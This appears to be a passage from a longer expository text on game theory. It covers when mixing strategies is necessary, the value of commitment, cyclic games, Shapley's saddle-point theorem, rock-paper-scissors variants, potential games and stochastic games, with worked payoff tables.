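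A safe action can earn less than mixing. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, describes an army that can attack in the north, attack in the south or stay on the defensive, while the enemy prepares for an attack in one of the two places. An unexpected attack earns the army 4, an expected attack 0, and defence 1 in either case. If the army chooses between north and south by tossing a coin, it averages 2 whatever the enemy does. Defence has an exploitability of 1 because the army gives up this higher average, even though the enemy gains nothing by predicting defence. Risk aversion doesn't justify defending, because the payoffs already account for attitudes to risk. Rasmusen suggests that payoffs of 0, 1 and 4 might stand for 0, 100 and 800 square miles of territory.

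Defence would do as well as the coin toss if it paid 2, and better if it paid more. But the game would have no pure equilibrium until defence paid 4, because an unexpected attack would still earn more. So if defence paid at least 2 but less than 4, the army could safely choose it every time even though the game had no pure equilibrium.

### When predictability pays

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who replies as well as he can also does as much damage as he can. If the players' interests are only partly opposed, his best reply may suit her. In this game her payoffs come first:

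| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

The best responses go from Top to Right, Right to Bottom, Bottom to Left, and Left back to Top, so the game is cyclic. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time, and the row player averages 1.5 while the column player averages 0.5. If the row player announces Top and can't change her mind, the column player replies with Right. She then gets 2 and he gets 1, so both do better than in the equilibrium even though he knows exactly what she will do.

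In equilibrium, Top earns her 1 when he plays Left and 2 when he plays Right, for an average of 1.5. If he knows that she will play Top, he always plays Right, and she earns 2 for certain. In any cyclic two-by-two game, her equilibrium payoff is a weighted average of the two entries in each of her rows. If he correctly predicts her action, she therefore gains when his best reply leads to the larger entry in that row and loses when it leads to the smaller one.

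Announcing Top and announcing Bottom can't both benefit the row player. If her payoffs against Left and Right are a and b from Top and c and d from Bottom, the cycle here means that a > c and d > b. She gains from announcing Top if b > a, and from announcing Bottom if c > d. Both together would require b > a > c > d > b, which is impossible. In the example, if she announced Bottom, he would play Left and she would get 0. The column player can't gain from announcing either of his actions. She would play Top if she knew he would play Left, and Bottom if she knew he would play Right, so he would get 0 either way instead of 0.5.

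She can do better still by announcing a mixture. If she plays Top with any probability p above one half, he prefers Right, and she averages 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p. With p = 0.51 this is 2.49. At exactly one half he is indifferent, so she gets 2.5 if he chooses Right but only 0.5 if he chooses Left. She can therefore get as close to 2.5 as she likes without relying on him to choose Right when he is indifferent.

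This works only if the row player's announcement that she will play Top is binding. Once the column player has settled on Right, she would rather play Bottom, which gives her 3, than Top, which gives her 2. If he suspects that she will switch to Bottom, he will play Left. To make her announcement credible, she needs to move first where he can see her, sign a contract, or have a reputation to protect in later play.

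The same payoffs turn up in a more familiar setting. In Rasmusen's Welfare Game, a government wants to aid a pauper only if he looks for work, and the pauper looks for work only if he can't depend on aid:

| | Pauper works | Pauper loafs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Government aids** | 3, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Government doesn't aid** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The pauper has the same payoffs as the row player who gained by announcing Top, with looking for work as Top and aid as Right. In equilibrium the government gives aid half the time and the pauper looks for work 20 per cent of the time. He averages 1.5 and the government −0.2. If he were known to always look for work, he would get aid every time, which would be worth 2 to him and 3 to the government. The government, however, would lose by choosing one action for certain, since it gets −1 if the pauper knows he will get aid and also −1 if he knows he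 won't. But it would gain by committing to the right mixture. If the pauper knew that it gave aid slightly less than half the time, he would look for work, and the government would average nearly 1.

### Commitment

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, study games in which one player, the leader, commits to an action or a mixture of actions, and the other, the follower, always chooses a best reply. For finite two-player games, they find that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as her payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act on private recommendations from a shared random device. The comparison is between sets because the leader can have several equilibrium payoffs when the follower has more than one best reply. Most of their conclusions no longer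 hold with three or more players.

A leader who can commit only to a pure action may do worse than if both players moved simultaneously, as in the open version of matching pennies. In a zero-sum game, committing to the equilibrium mixture neither helps nor hurts her, because it earns her the value of the game and no announced mixture can earn more.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) adds a result that bears directly on cyclic games. 

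The paper proves that in a non-degenerate game (one without certain ties), if the leader's best possible commitment is a pure action, that action and the follower's best reply form an equilibrium. So if a non-degenerate game has no pure equilibrium, the leader's best commitment is a mixture.

Suppose her best commitment were Top, and his only best reply to Top were Right. If some other action earned her more against Right, she could commit to playing that action with a small probability and Top otherwise. He would still reply with Right, and she would earn more than from Top alone. So Top must be a best response to Right, which makes the pair a pure equilibrium. The argument fails if he has more than one best reply to her commitment. In the game with the option to stay out, for example, staying out for certain is one of her best commitments, although the game has no pure equilibrium.

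### Security against equilibrium play

In a zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium mixture is also her most secure one. In other games the two can differ even when they earn the same on average. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives a game equivalent to one that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

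This game is cyclic. In its only equilibrium, she plays Top with probability 3/4 and he plays Left with probability 1/2, so she averages 3 and he averages 4. But her equilibrium mixture earns her 3 only if he plays his, and it averages 2 if he always plays Right. She could earn exactly 3 whatever he did by playing Top and Bottom half the time each. He could likewise earn 4 whatever she did by playing Left with probability 1/4, while his equilibrium mixture could earn him as little as 3.

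According to Ismail, John Harsanyi held in 1966 that players of such games should use their most secure mixtures, while Aumann and Maschler didn't know what to recommend but thought the secure mixtures seemed preferable. Although the secure mixtures protect both players, they aren't best responses to each other, as equilibrium mixtures are. Each player would gain by switching if the other didn't. If she expects him to play Left a quarter of the time, Bottom earns her 4 and Top only 2, so she has a reason to play Bottom for certain. If he expects that, he will play Left, which earns him 13.

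Ismail also shows that the case for security is fragile by adding a third action, "trick", for each player. A player who chooses it gets 0, and the opponent loses a tiny amount unless he or she has chosen it too. Every mixture of Top and Bottom now guarantees her slightly less than 0, so her most secure action is "trick". The old equilibrium, worth 3 to her and 4 to him, still exists. He has no incentive to hurt her with "trick", because he would get 0 instead of the 4 he gets in that equilibrium.

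The same caution applies to the game in which she gains by announcing Top. There she can guarantee herself only 1, because he can always play Left, and her equilibrium payoff is 1.5. In a cyclic two-by-two game, if his best reply to one of her actions helps her, he can hold her below her equilibrium payoff by always playing his other action. If neither of his best replies helps her, she can guarantee her equilibrium payoff with a suitable mixture, as in the game that Ismail discusses. But if she played Top, he would hurt himself by holding her to 1, since Left would earn him 0 and Right would earn him 1. Her security level there is what she would get against an opponent willing to do that.

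Aumann and Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972) was mainly about zero-sum games with several moves. They accepted that minimax play is intuitively satisfactory in a single matrix game, but gave examples to cast doubt on the usual conclusion that it must then also be satisfactory in a game described move by move.

### What an opponent needs in order to exploit a fixed choice

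An opponent can exploit a player's fixed choice only if he can predict it, has a reply that earns him more than his equilibrium play does, and gains at her expense. Rasmusen mentions telephone companies that monitor their operators' conversations at random to check that they are polite. Suppose a company monitored only the morning calls, and its operators preferred not to bother being polite when nobody was listening. Once they knew the schedule, they could be polite until noon and rude afterwards, and the company would lose. They couldn't take advantage of the schedule if they never found it out, and they wouldn't want to if they were polite by nature. If the company cared only about its morning customers, it would lose nothing even if every operator knew the schedule.

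## Which larger games have no pure equilibrium, and which actions must be mixed?

When each player has only two actions, a best-response cycle rules out a pure equilibrium, and both players mix both of their actions. But a game with three or more actions can have both a cycle and a pure equilibrium. It can also have a cycle that includes an action its player never plays in equilibrium.

The standard example of a larger cyclic game is rock-paper-scissors. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. The winner takes a dollar from the loser, and two equal choices draw. The row player's payoffs are:

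| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

### Best responses as a graph

Cycles are easier to find in a drawing with a dot for each action of each player and an arrow from each dot to the other player's best response to that action. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, call this a best-response digraph (a directed graph). In rock-paper-scissors, the arrows go from her Rock to his Paper, her Scissors, his Rock, her Paper, his Scissors and back to her Rock, forming one loop through all six dots.

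In this drawing, a pure equilibrium is a loop of two arrows, and any longer loop is a best-response cycle. Suppose every action has a unique best response. Exactly one arrow then leaves each dot, so two different loops can't share a dot. Because there are only finitely many dots, a path that follows the arrows must eventually return to a dot it has already visited, and it then repeats the same loop forever. So every finite game has at least one loop, and a game without a pure equilibrium must have a longer one. If there are ties, several arrows may leave a dot, but the same argument works after picking one arrow for each dot. Among large games with independent random payoffs, about 37 per cent have no pure equilibrium, according to limits that Karelas and colleagues tabulate, and almost all large random zero-sum games have none.

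A cycle doesn't rule out a pure equilibrium, though. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors that beats the other three. Call it Bomb. In their version Bomb wins the full dollar, which creates ties, so suppose it wins only fifty cents:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
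| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Bomb** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best response to Rock is still Paper, which wins a dollar, while Bomb would win fifty cents, so the old loop of six arrows remains. But the best response to Bomb is Bomb, because everything else loses to it. So the graph has two separate loops, and players who start with Rock and keep choosing best responses never reach the pure equilibrium.

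That equilibrium is nevertheless the only one. Each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by playing Bomb, so the value of the game is 0. Any mixture that sometimes uses Rock, Paper or Scissors loses on average to an opponent who always plays Bomb, so it guarantees less than 0 and cannot be an equilibrium strategy.

### Small cycles in zero-sum games

Lloyd Shapley proved in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that the payoff matrix of a zero-sum game has a saddle point if every two-by-two submatrix, formed by keeping only two actions for each player, has one. So if a matrix has no saddle point, at least one of its two-by-two submatrices has none either.

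The proof is by contradiction. Let v be the value of the game, and count the entries greater than v in each column. Take a column with the smallest count, call it column 1, and suppose its count is not zero. Then some row, say row 1, has an entry greater than v in column 1. Row 1 must also have an entry of at most v in some other column, say column 2, because otherwise the row player could guarantee more than v by always playing row 1.

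Column 2 has at least as many entries greater than v as column 1 does. Row 1 adds to the count for column 1 but not to the count for column 2. So at least one other row, say row 2, must add to the count for column 2 but not to the count for column 1. These two rows and columns look like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row 1** | greater than v | at most v |
| **Row 2** | at most v | greater than v |

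Both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other, so this submatrix has no saddle point, which contradicts the assumption. Some column therefore has no entry greater than v. The same argument with the players' roles swapped shows that some row has no entry less than v. The entry where this row and column cross must equal v. It is therefore the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, which makes it a saddle point.

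It follows that every zero-sum game without a saddle point contains a cyclic two-by-two game. In rock-paper-scissors, one appears if she keeps Rock and Paper and he keeps Paper and Scissors:

| | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rock** | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 0 | −1 |

Suppose she can play only Rock or Paper in rock-paper-scissors, and he can play only Paper or Scissors. Rock gives her −1 against Paper and 1 against Scissors, while Paper gives her 0 and −1. This game is cyclic because the 1 and the 0, on one diagonal, are both larger than the two −1s on the other. Six of the nine two-by-two submatrices of rock-paper-scissors are cyclic. In the other three, both players have the same two actions, and the pure equilibrium is for both to play the one that beats the other. A cycle in a submatrix need not be a best-response cycle in the full game. In the small game above, her best response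 to Paper is Paper, which draws, but in the full game it is Scissors, which wins.

Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2008), in *Minimal and local minimal games and game forms*, strengthened the theorem. From any matrix without a saddle point, it is possible to reach a cyclic two-by-two game by deleting one row or column at a time without creating a saddle point on the way. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, she can give up Scissors first and he can then give up Rock. The order of deletion can matter, as an example in Gurvich and Naumova (2023), in *More on discrete convexity*, shows:

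| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This game has a small cycle in the top left corner and another in the bottom right. Deleting any one of the first two rows or columns leaves a game without a saddle point, but deleting any one of the last two rows or columns creates one. So deletions that avoid creating a saddle point can lead to the cycle in the bottom right but not to the one in the top left.

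The equilibrium is also in the bottom right. She plays rows 3 and 4 with probability 1/2 each, he does the same with columns 3 and 4, and the value is 1/2. Against his mixture, rows 1 and 2 earn her 0, and if he played column 1 or 2 against hers, he would lose 1. The cycle in the top left corner has no effect on play, so finding a small cycle in a larger game doesn't show which actions the players mix.

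The converse of Shapley's theorem is false, since the game with Bomb contains the cyclic submatrices of rock-paper-scissors and still has a saddle point. The condition on submatrices is very demanding. Shapley proved that if every two-by-two submatrix has a saddle point, then at least one player has an action whose best result is no better than the worst result of another of that player's actions. The player can delete the first action without loss, and the smaller game still satisfies the condition, so deletions can continue until each player has one action left. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2008) call such games dominance-solvable in *Criteria or solvability of bimatrix games based on excluding certain 2×2 subgames*. Le Her is not dominance-solvable, because the deletions stop with two thresholds left for each player.

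The two-by-two theorem holds even with ties, but its extension to larger submatrices can fail. If no row or column contains two equal entries, a game has a saddle point whenever every submatrix of some fixed size, at least two by two, has one. Shapley gives a three-by-three game with two equal entries in one column that has no saddle point, although removing any one of the column player's three actions creates one.

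### Symmetric zero-sum games

Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. In a symmetric zero-sum game, one action beats another if it earns more than 0 against it. Duersch and colleagues found that a symmetric zero-sum game has no pure equilibrium exactly when every action loses to some other action. They call a game that meets this condition a generalised rock-paper-scissors game.

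If some action loses to no other, it guarantees at least 0. When both players choose it, neither can gain by switching, so there is a pure equilibrium. Conversely, suppose there is a pure equilibrium. The value of a symmetric zero-sum game is 0 because the players are in the same position. The column player's equilibrium action must therefore hold the row player to 0 or less whatever she does, so no action beats it.

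A symmetric zero-sum game needs at least three actions before anyone has to randomise, because with only two, each would have to beat the other, which is impossible. Matching pennies has only two actions, but it isn't symmetric in this sense, because one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

Von Neumann had a way to make any zero-sum game symmetric, which extends the test to all of them. The two players play the game twice at once, each taking each role once, and add up the results. In matching pennies, a plan for this double game is a pair of sides, such as Head when trying to match and Tail when trying to differ, or HT for short. The results are:

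- HT wins both games against HH.
- TT wins both games against HT.
- TH wins both games against TT.
- HH wins both games against TH.

In every other pairing, each player wins one of the two games. So the doubled version of matching pennies is a rock-paper-scissors game with four actions, and since every plan loses to another, the original game has no saddle point. The players don't need all four plans, though. A player can guarantee herself an average of 0 by mixing only HH and TT, tossing one coin and using the same side in both roles.

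A game with no pure equilibrium can also include an action that nobody plays in equilibrium. Suppose Rock-Paper-Scissors has a fourth action, Pebble, that beats Scissors but loses to Rock and Paper. Every action loses to some other, so there is no pure equilibrium. Against an opponent who plays Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each, Pebble loses twice as often as it wins and averages −1/3. The other three actions average 0, so nobody plays Pebble in equilibrium.

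Duersch and colleagues also prove that a finite symmetric zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium if its actions can be ordered so that, against each action of the opponent, payoffs rise to a single peak and then fall. An order of three actions fails this condition exactly when the middle action is the worst reply to some action. In rock-paper-scissors every order fails, because every action is the worst reply to another: Scissors to Rock, Rock to Paper, and Paper to Scissors.

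These results also apply to any symmetric game in which each player cares only about the difference between their payoffs, because the game then becomes symmetric and zero-sum. In Chicken, for example, each driver normally wants to swerve if the other won't. If both care only about doing better than the other, going straight beats swerving and draws with itself, so the game has a pure equilibrium in which both go straight and crash.

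### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes

The players' probabilities in the standard game follow from its symmetry between the three actions, and each gets one third. Suppose instead that Rock wins two dollars from Scissors, while the other two wins still pay one. Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors. The expected payoffs are then:

| Action | Expected payoff |
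| --- | --- |
| Rock | 2s − p |
| Paper | r − s |
| Scissors | p − 2r |

If both players mix all three actions in equilibrium, each action's expected payoff must equal 0, the value of the game. Setting Paper's payoff to 0 gives r = s, and setting Rock's to 0 gives p = 2s. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are 1/4 for Rock, 1/2 for Paper and 1/4 for Scissors.

Doubling the prize for winning with Rock makes both players use Rock less often and Paper, which beats Rock, more often. If either player kept playing each action a third of the time, the other could gain an average of 1/3 of a dollar a round by always playing Rock.

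Let Rock win a from Scissors, Paper win b from Rock, and Scissors win c from Paper. The same equations show that Rock, Paper and Scissors get probabilities in the proportion c : a : b, so each action's probability is proportional to the prize in the contest between the other two. If Rock's win paid 98 dollars and the other two wins paid one dollar each, both players would choose Paper 98 per cent of the time. No finite prize makes it safe to play Paper every time, because an opponent who could predict it would play Scissors and win a dollar.

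If a sponsor paid for Rock's bigger prize, so that she won two dollars but he still lost only one, the game would no longer be zero-sum. He would play 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 to keep her indifferent, and she would still play each action a third of the time, because his payoffs would not have changed. This is the own-payoff result with three actions.

### A larger cycle with no smaller one inside it

Without the assumption that one player's gain is the other's loss, Shapley's two-by-two theorem fails. The simplest counterexample is a game from the same 1964 paper. It has three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and its table has an outcome instead of payoffs in each cell:

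| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | A | C | B |
| **Centre** | B | A | C |
| **Bottom** | C | B | A |

She prefers A to B and B to C. He prefers B to A and A to C. So they disagree about which outcome is best, but both want to avoid C.

Her best response to any column is the row that gives A, and his best response to any row is the column that gives B. No cell has both, so there is no pure equilibrium. The best responses cycle from Top to Right, Bottom, Middle, Centre, Left and back to Top.

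Every two-by-two subgame nevertheless has a pure equilibrium. If he cannot play Right, he can no longer get B when she plays Top, so his best response to Top is Left, which gives A. A is also her favourite outcome, so Top and Left are then a pure equilibrium. If instead she cannot play Top, she can no longer get A when he plays Left, so her best response to Left is Centre. This gives him B, his favourite, so her playing Centre and him playing Left is an equilibrium. Removing any other row or column also leaves a pure equilibrium. Removing one action from each player gives nine possible subgames. Three are like the concert game, with two pure equilibria, and in the other six exactly one player has a dominant action.

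The pattern works for any number of actions. A goes on the diagonal, B goes just to the left of each A (in the last column for the first row), and C fills the remaining cells. With two actions per player, no cells are left for C, and the game is matching pennies, with A as a match and B as a mismatch. With three, it is Shapley's game. Each A fails to be an equilibrium only because of the B in its row, and each B fails only because of the A in its column. The A and B cells form a single closed chain, so deleting any row or column turns at least one of them into a pure equilibrium.

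For general payoffs, checking subgames up to any fixed size therefore can't be enough. Gurvich and Naumova give the exact conditions for a game to have no pure equilibrium but gain one when any single row or column is deleted. All such games are square. In each column, the row player's unique best cell must be a second-best cell for the column player in its row, and the same must hold with the players swapped. Zero-sum games of this kind can't be larger than two by two, which is the strengthened version of Shapley's theorem.

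Both players must use all three of their actions in Shapley's game. If the row player never plays Bottom, Left is better for the column player than Middle, since it gives A instead of C against Top, and B instead of A against Centre. So he never plays Middle. But then Top is better for her than Centre, since it gives A instead of B against Left, and B instead of C against Right. She would then play only Top, which can't happen in equilibrium because best responses are unique and the game has no pure equilibrium. The same argument works for her other rows. If he gave up a column, one of her rows would become worse than another, so she would give up a row, but she must use all three.

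Each row and each column contains every outcome once, so if both players choose each action a third of the time, both are indifferent. This is the only equilibrium. (Shapley used the game to show that players who learn from each other's past choices may never settle on it.)

A binding announcement can raise her payoff in this game too. If A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, she averages 19/3, or about 6.3, in equilibrium, but announcing Top would earn her 9, because he would reply with Right. If B were worth only 1 to her, announcing Top would earn her 1, less than her equilibrium average of 11/3.

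### Repairing the theorem

Endre Boros, Vladimir Gurvich and their co-authors looked for conditions on two-by-two subgames that guarantee a pure equilibrium for general payoffs. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (Gurvich, 2017) describes their method. They first sorted two-by-two games into fifteen types by the players' preferences, including ties. Only the cyclic type has no pure equilibrium. They then collected the combinations of types that can occur together in a game without a pure equilibrium, and kept only the smallest ones.

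There are five types or combinations of types. One is the cyclic type alone. Another, found in Shapley's game, combines the concert type with the type in which exactly one player has a dominant action. The other three involve ties, and the largest requires a game with four actions for each player.

A rule that guarantees a pure equilibrium must forbid at least one type from each of these five combinations. There are six smallest ways to do so, and the group proved that all six rules are correct, so no stronger rule is possible in terms of these fifteen types. For games without ties, the rules reduce to one simple rule, which guarantees a pure equilibrium if no two-by-two subgame is cyclic and the subgames don't include both the concert type and the type with one dominant action.

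Boros and colleagues had already proved a related result for games without ties, an assumption the result needs. If every two-by-two subgame is dominance-solvable, which excludes the cyclic and concert types, then so is the whole game. In *Pure nash equilibria in bimatrix games*, Krishnamurthy and Mallozzi (2025) instead add conditions on the structure of the whole game, under which it has a pure equilibrium if every two-by-two subgame has one.

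All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the game with Bomb shows.

### Better responses and potentials

Another approach looks at players' improvements instead of subgames. A better response is any switch that raises the player's own payoff, even if it isn't the best one available. A better-response cycle is a sequence of such switches that returns to its starting cell. It is enough to consider cycles in which the players take turns, because two improvements in a row by the same player can be merged into one (Golden, 2026, *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*).

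Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that a finite game has no better-response cycles exactly when it has a generalised ordinal potential. Such a potential assigns a number to each cell so that the number rises whenever a player makes a switch that raises their own payoff. In the concert game, for example, we can assign 1 to the two cells in which the players go to the same concert and 0 to the other two.

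If each improvement raises the number, a sequence of improvements can't return to its start. Conversely, suppose there are no better-response cycles, and give each cell the number of cells from which a sequence of improvements leads to it, counting the cell itself. Whenever a switch from one cell to another is an improvement, every cell that leads to the old one also leads to the new one. The new cell's number also includes the new cell itself, which the old cell's number doesn't because the new cell can't lead back to the old one, so the new cell's number is higher.

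In a game with a potential and finitely many cells, the players can't keep improving forever, so they must stop at a cell where neither can improve, which is a pure equilibrium. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) proves this for ordinal potentials, a slightly stricter kind, and adds that any cell with the highest potential is a pure equilibrium. So a finite game without a pure equilibrium always has a better-response cycle. A game with such a cycle can still have a pure equilibrium, as the game with Bomb does.

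A four-cell better-response cycle is the same thing as a cyclic two-by-two subgame. Shapley's three-by-three game has no such subgame, so its shortest better-response cycle has six cells. Golden finds that six cells is also the minimum in games with strategic complementarities, where each player gains more from raising their action when the other player's action is higher.

A two-by-two game with complementarities can't have a four-cell cycle. In the earlier notation, her differences a − c and d − b have a positive sum in such a game, and so do his differences e − f and h − g, but in a cyclic game one player's two differences are both negative. Golden gives a three-by-three example with complementarities and a cycle of six cells. Games with complementarities always have a pure equilibrium, so this is another case in which players don't have to mix despite a cycle.

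### When can a player mix all her actions?

In equilibrium, a player mixes all of her actions only if the opponent's mixture makes her indifferent between them. Herold and Kuzmics (2024) show in *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference* that, in effect, he has such a mixture if and only if none of her mixtures earns strictly more than another against every one of his actions.

The condition is necessary because if one of her mixtures earned more than another against each of his actions, it would also earn more against any mixture of them. She could then never be indifferent between all of her actions, since indifference would make all of her mixtures equally good. The proof that the condition is also sufficient uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a system of linear equations has a nonnegative solution.

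With three actions, the condition can be drawn in a plane, with an arrow from the origin for each of his actions. The arrow's horizontal part is how much better her first action does than her second against that action, and its vertical part is how much better her second does than her third. He has to choose probabilities that make the weighted sum of the arrows zero. This is possible exactly when no line through the origin has all the arrows strictly on one side.

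Herold and Kuzmics apply this to symmetric three-action games, setting aside some ties. They find all the games that have only one symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players use the same mixture) and in which that equilibrium uses all three actions. After rescaling the payoffs, these fall into six classes. Rock-paper-scissors belongs to a class that needs no further conditions. Here is a game from another class, in which both players have the actions X, Y and Z. Each cell shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

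| | against X | against Y | against Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **X** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Y** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Z** | t | 1 | t |

For every t between 0 and 1, the best response to X is Y, the best response to Y is Z, and the best response to Z is X. This cycle includes all three actions for both players, so the game never has a pure equilibrium. But the players mix all three actions only if t is less than 1/2.

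When t = 1/4, the arrows for X, Y and Z are (−1, 3/4), (1/2, −1) and (1, −1/4). Weighted by probabilities of 7/16, 4/16 and 5/16, they sum to zero. If the opponent plays X, Y and Z with these probabilities, each action earns 7/16. These probabilities give the game's only equilibrium.

Now take t = 3/4. An equal mixture of X and Y earns 1/2 against X, 1/4 against Y and 1/2 against Z. Z earns 3/4, 1 and 3/4, which is more in every case. So no player can use both X and Y in an equilibrium, because she would gain by moving equal amounts of probability from them to Z. The game now has three equilibria:

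| Equilibrium | Row player | Column player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | X 1/4, Z 3/4 | X 1/4, Z 3/4 |
| Row player uses X, column player uses Y | X 3/4, Z 1/4 | Y 1/3, Z 2/3 |
| Row player uses Y, column player uses X | Y 1/3, Z 2/3 | X 3/4, Z 1/4 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, X and Z earn 3/4 and Y earns 1/4. Y earns less even though it is the best response to X, because the opponent plays X only a quarter of the time. So the cycle shows that both players must mix, but which actions they use depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

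A symmetric game with an equilibrium in which both players mix all their actions may also have pure equilibria. This happens in two of the six classes, where the players choose different actions in the pure equilibria, as in Chicken. For equilibria that aren't necessarily symmetric, Herold and Kuzmics cite a result that Weinstein published in 2020. A two-player game has an equilibrium in which both players mix all their actions exactly when neither player has a mixture that does at least as well as another of their mixtures against every opposing action and better against at least one. Milchtaich and Ostrowski, in *On Some Saddle Point Matrices and Applications to Completely Mixed Equilibrium*, give formulas for the probabilities and payoffs in such an equilibrium.

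## When does one stage of a longer game require randomising?

In a longer game, an action affects both the current payoff and what the players face next. The effect on later stages can make randomising necessary in a stage whose own payoffs have a saddle point, or unnecessary in one whose own payoffs form a cycle.

The usual model comes from Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Two players with opposed interests move through a finite number of states. A state is the situation at the start of a stage, such as the score in a match, and both players know it. They choose their actions simultaneously, and the two actions determine what one player pays the other at that stage and how likely each next state is. Attia and Oliu-Barton's *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2019) points out that the players have to weigh high payoffs now against reaching states with high payoffs later.

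The continuation value of a cell is the expected payoff from the rest of the game after the players reach that cell. Adding it to each cell's immediate payoff turns the stage into an ordinary matrix game, so the tests for a single game apply.

### Two stages that the future changes

Suppose the row player's immediate payoffs in one stage of a zero-sum game are:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
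| **Top** | 3 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 |

The row player earns more from Top than from Bottom whatever the column player does, and he holds her payoff down by playing Right. The resulting payoff of 2 is a saddle point, so neither player has to randomise.

Now suppose that the game ends after this stage, unless the players choose Bottom and Right. In that case they go on to another stage that is worth 4 to her. The continuation values are 0 in three cells and 4 in the bottom right, and the totals are:

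| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 3 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 4 |

Both entries on one diagonal are now larger than both entries on the other, so the stage is cyclic. She plays Top with probability 3/4, he plays Left with probability 1/2, and the value is 2.5. If she played Top every time, as she would if only the immediate payoffs mattered, he could play Right and hold her payoff to 2.

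The stage becomes cyclic when the continuation value in the bottom right exceeds 2. If that value is x > 2, she plays Top with probability (x − 1)/x, and the stage's value is 3 − 2/x. As the second stage becomes more valuable, she tries to reach it less often, because he guards against it by playing Left more often. At x = 10, she plays Bottom one time in ten.

In the second example the future removes a cycle. Take matching pennies, and suppose that if she shows Head and he shows Tail, she loses her dollar but moves to a state worth 4 to her. The totals are:

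| | He plays Head | He plays Tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She plays Head** | 1 | 3 |
| **She plays Tail** | −1 | 1 |

The 1 in the top left is a saddle point. She can show Head every time, even if he knows it, because she would lose 3 instead of 1 by showing Tail. Any continuation value of at least 2 in the cell with the 3 has the same effect. Below 2, both players still have to mix.

Looking at the continuation values alone isn't enough either. In the first example, neither the immediate payoffs nor the continuation values contain a cycle, but their sum does.

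### When the future is the same in every cell

If every cell has the same continuation value, the future does not affect how the players play the stage. The continuation value adds the same constant to every entry, which raises the stage's value by that constant and leaves the players' comparisons unchanged. Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* lists this among the basic properties of the operation that turns continuation values into the value of a stage.

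Suppose two players play matching pennies a hundred times and add up the results. The last round is worth 0 on average, whatever happened earlier. Every outcome of round 99 therefore has the same continuation value, 0, so that round is ordinary matching pennies and is also worth 0. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so tossing a fair coin each time is optimal for both players.

Mixing evenly in every round, however many are left, is also her only optimal play. Suppose she would show Head more than half the time after some sequence of results that her own strategy can lead to. He could show Tail after that sequence and toss a fair coin in every other situation. The coin tosses would earn him 0 on average, and showing Tail would earn him more than 0, so his average payoff over the whole game would be positive.

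This can hold even when the continuation values differ. If the players care only about who wins a best-of-three match, winning the first round raises a player's chance of winning the match from 1/2 to 3/4, and losing it lowers the chance to 1/4. The continuation values then depend on who won the round, but the table still has the pattern of matching pennies, and both players still choose each action with probability 1/2.

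### Shapley's method

The examples so far used continuation values that were either given or calculated from a known last stage. In a game without a fixed last stage, the calculation seems circular, because the value of a stage depends on its continuation values, which depend on the values of later stages, and play may return to the original stage.

Les Étrennes, the guessing game from Montmort's letters, shows the difficulty if one rule is added. The prizes stay the same, but after a wrong guess there is now a 60 per cent chance that the father hides tokens again and lets his son have another go. Otherwise the game ends. If the whole game is worth v to the son, a wrong guess is worth 0.6v:

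| | Father holds even | Father holds odd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Son guesses "even"** | 4 | 0.6v |
| **Son guesses "odd"** | 0.6v | 1 |

The value of this table has to be v itself. Shapley's method starts with any guess at v, calculates the value of the table, puts that number back into the table as the new v, and repeats. Here are the results from two starting guesses, one too low and the other much too high:

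| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.800 | 4.571 |
| 2 | 0.933 | 2.743 |
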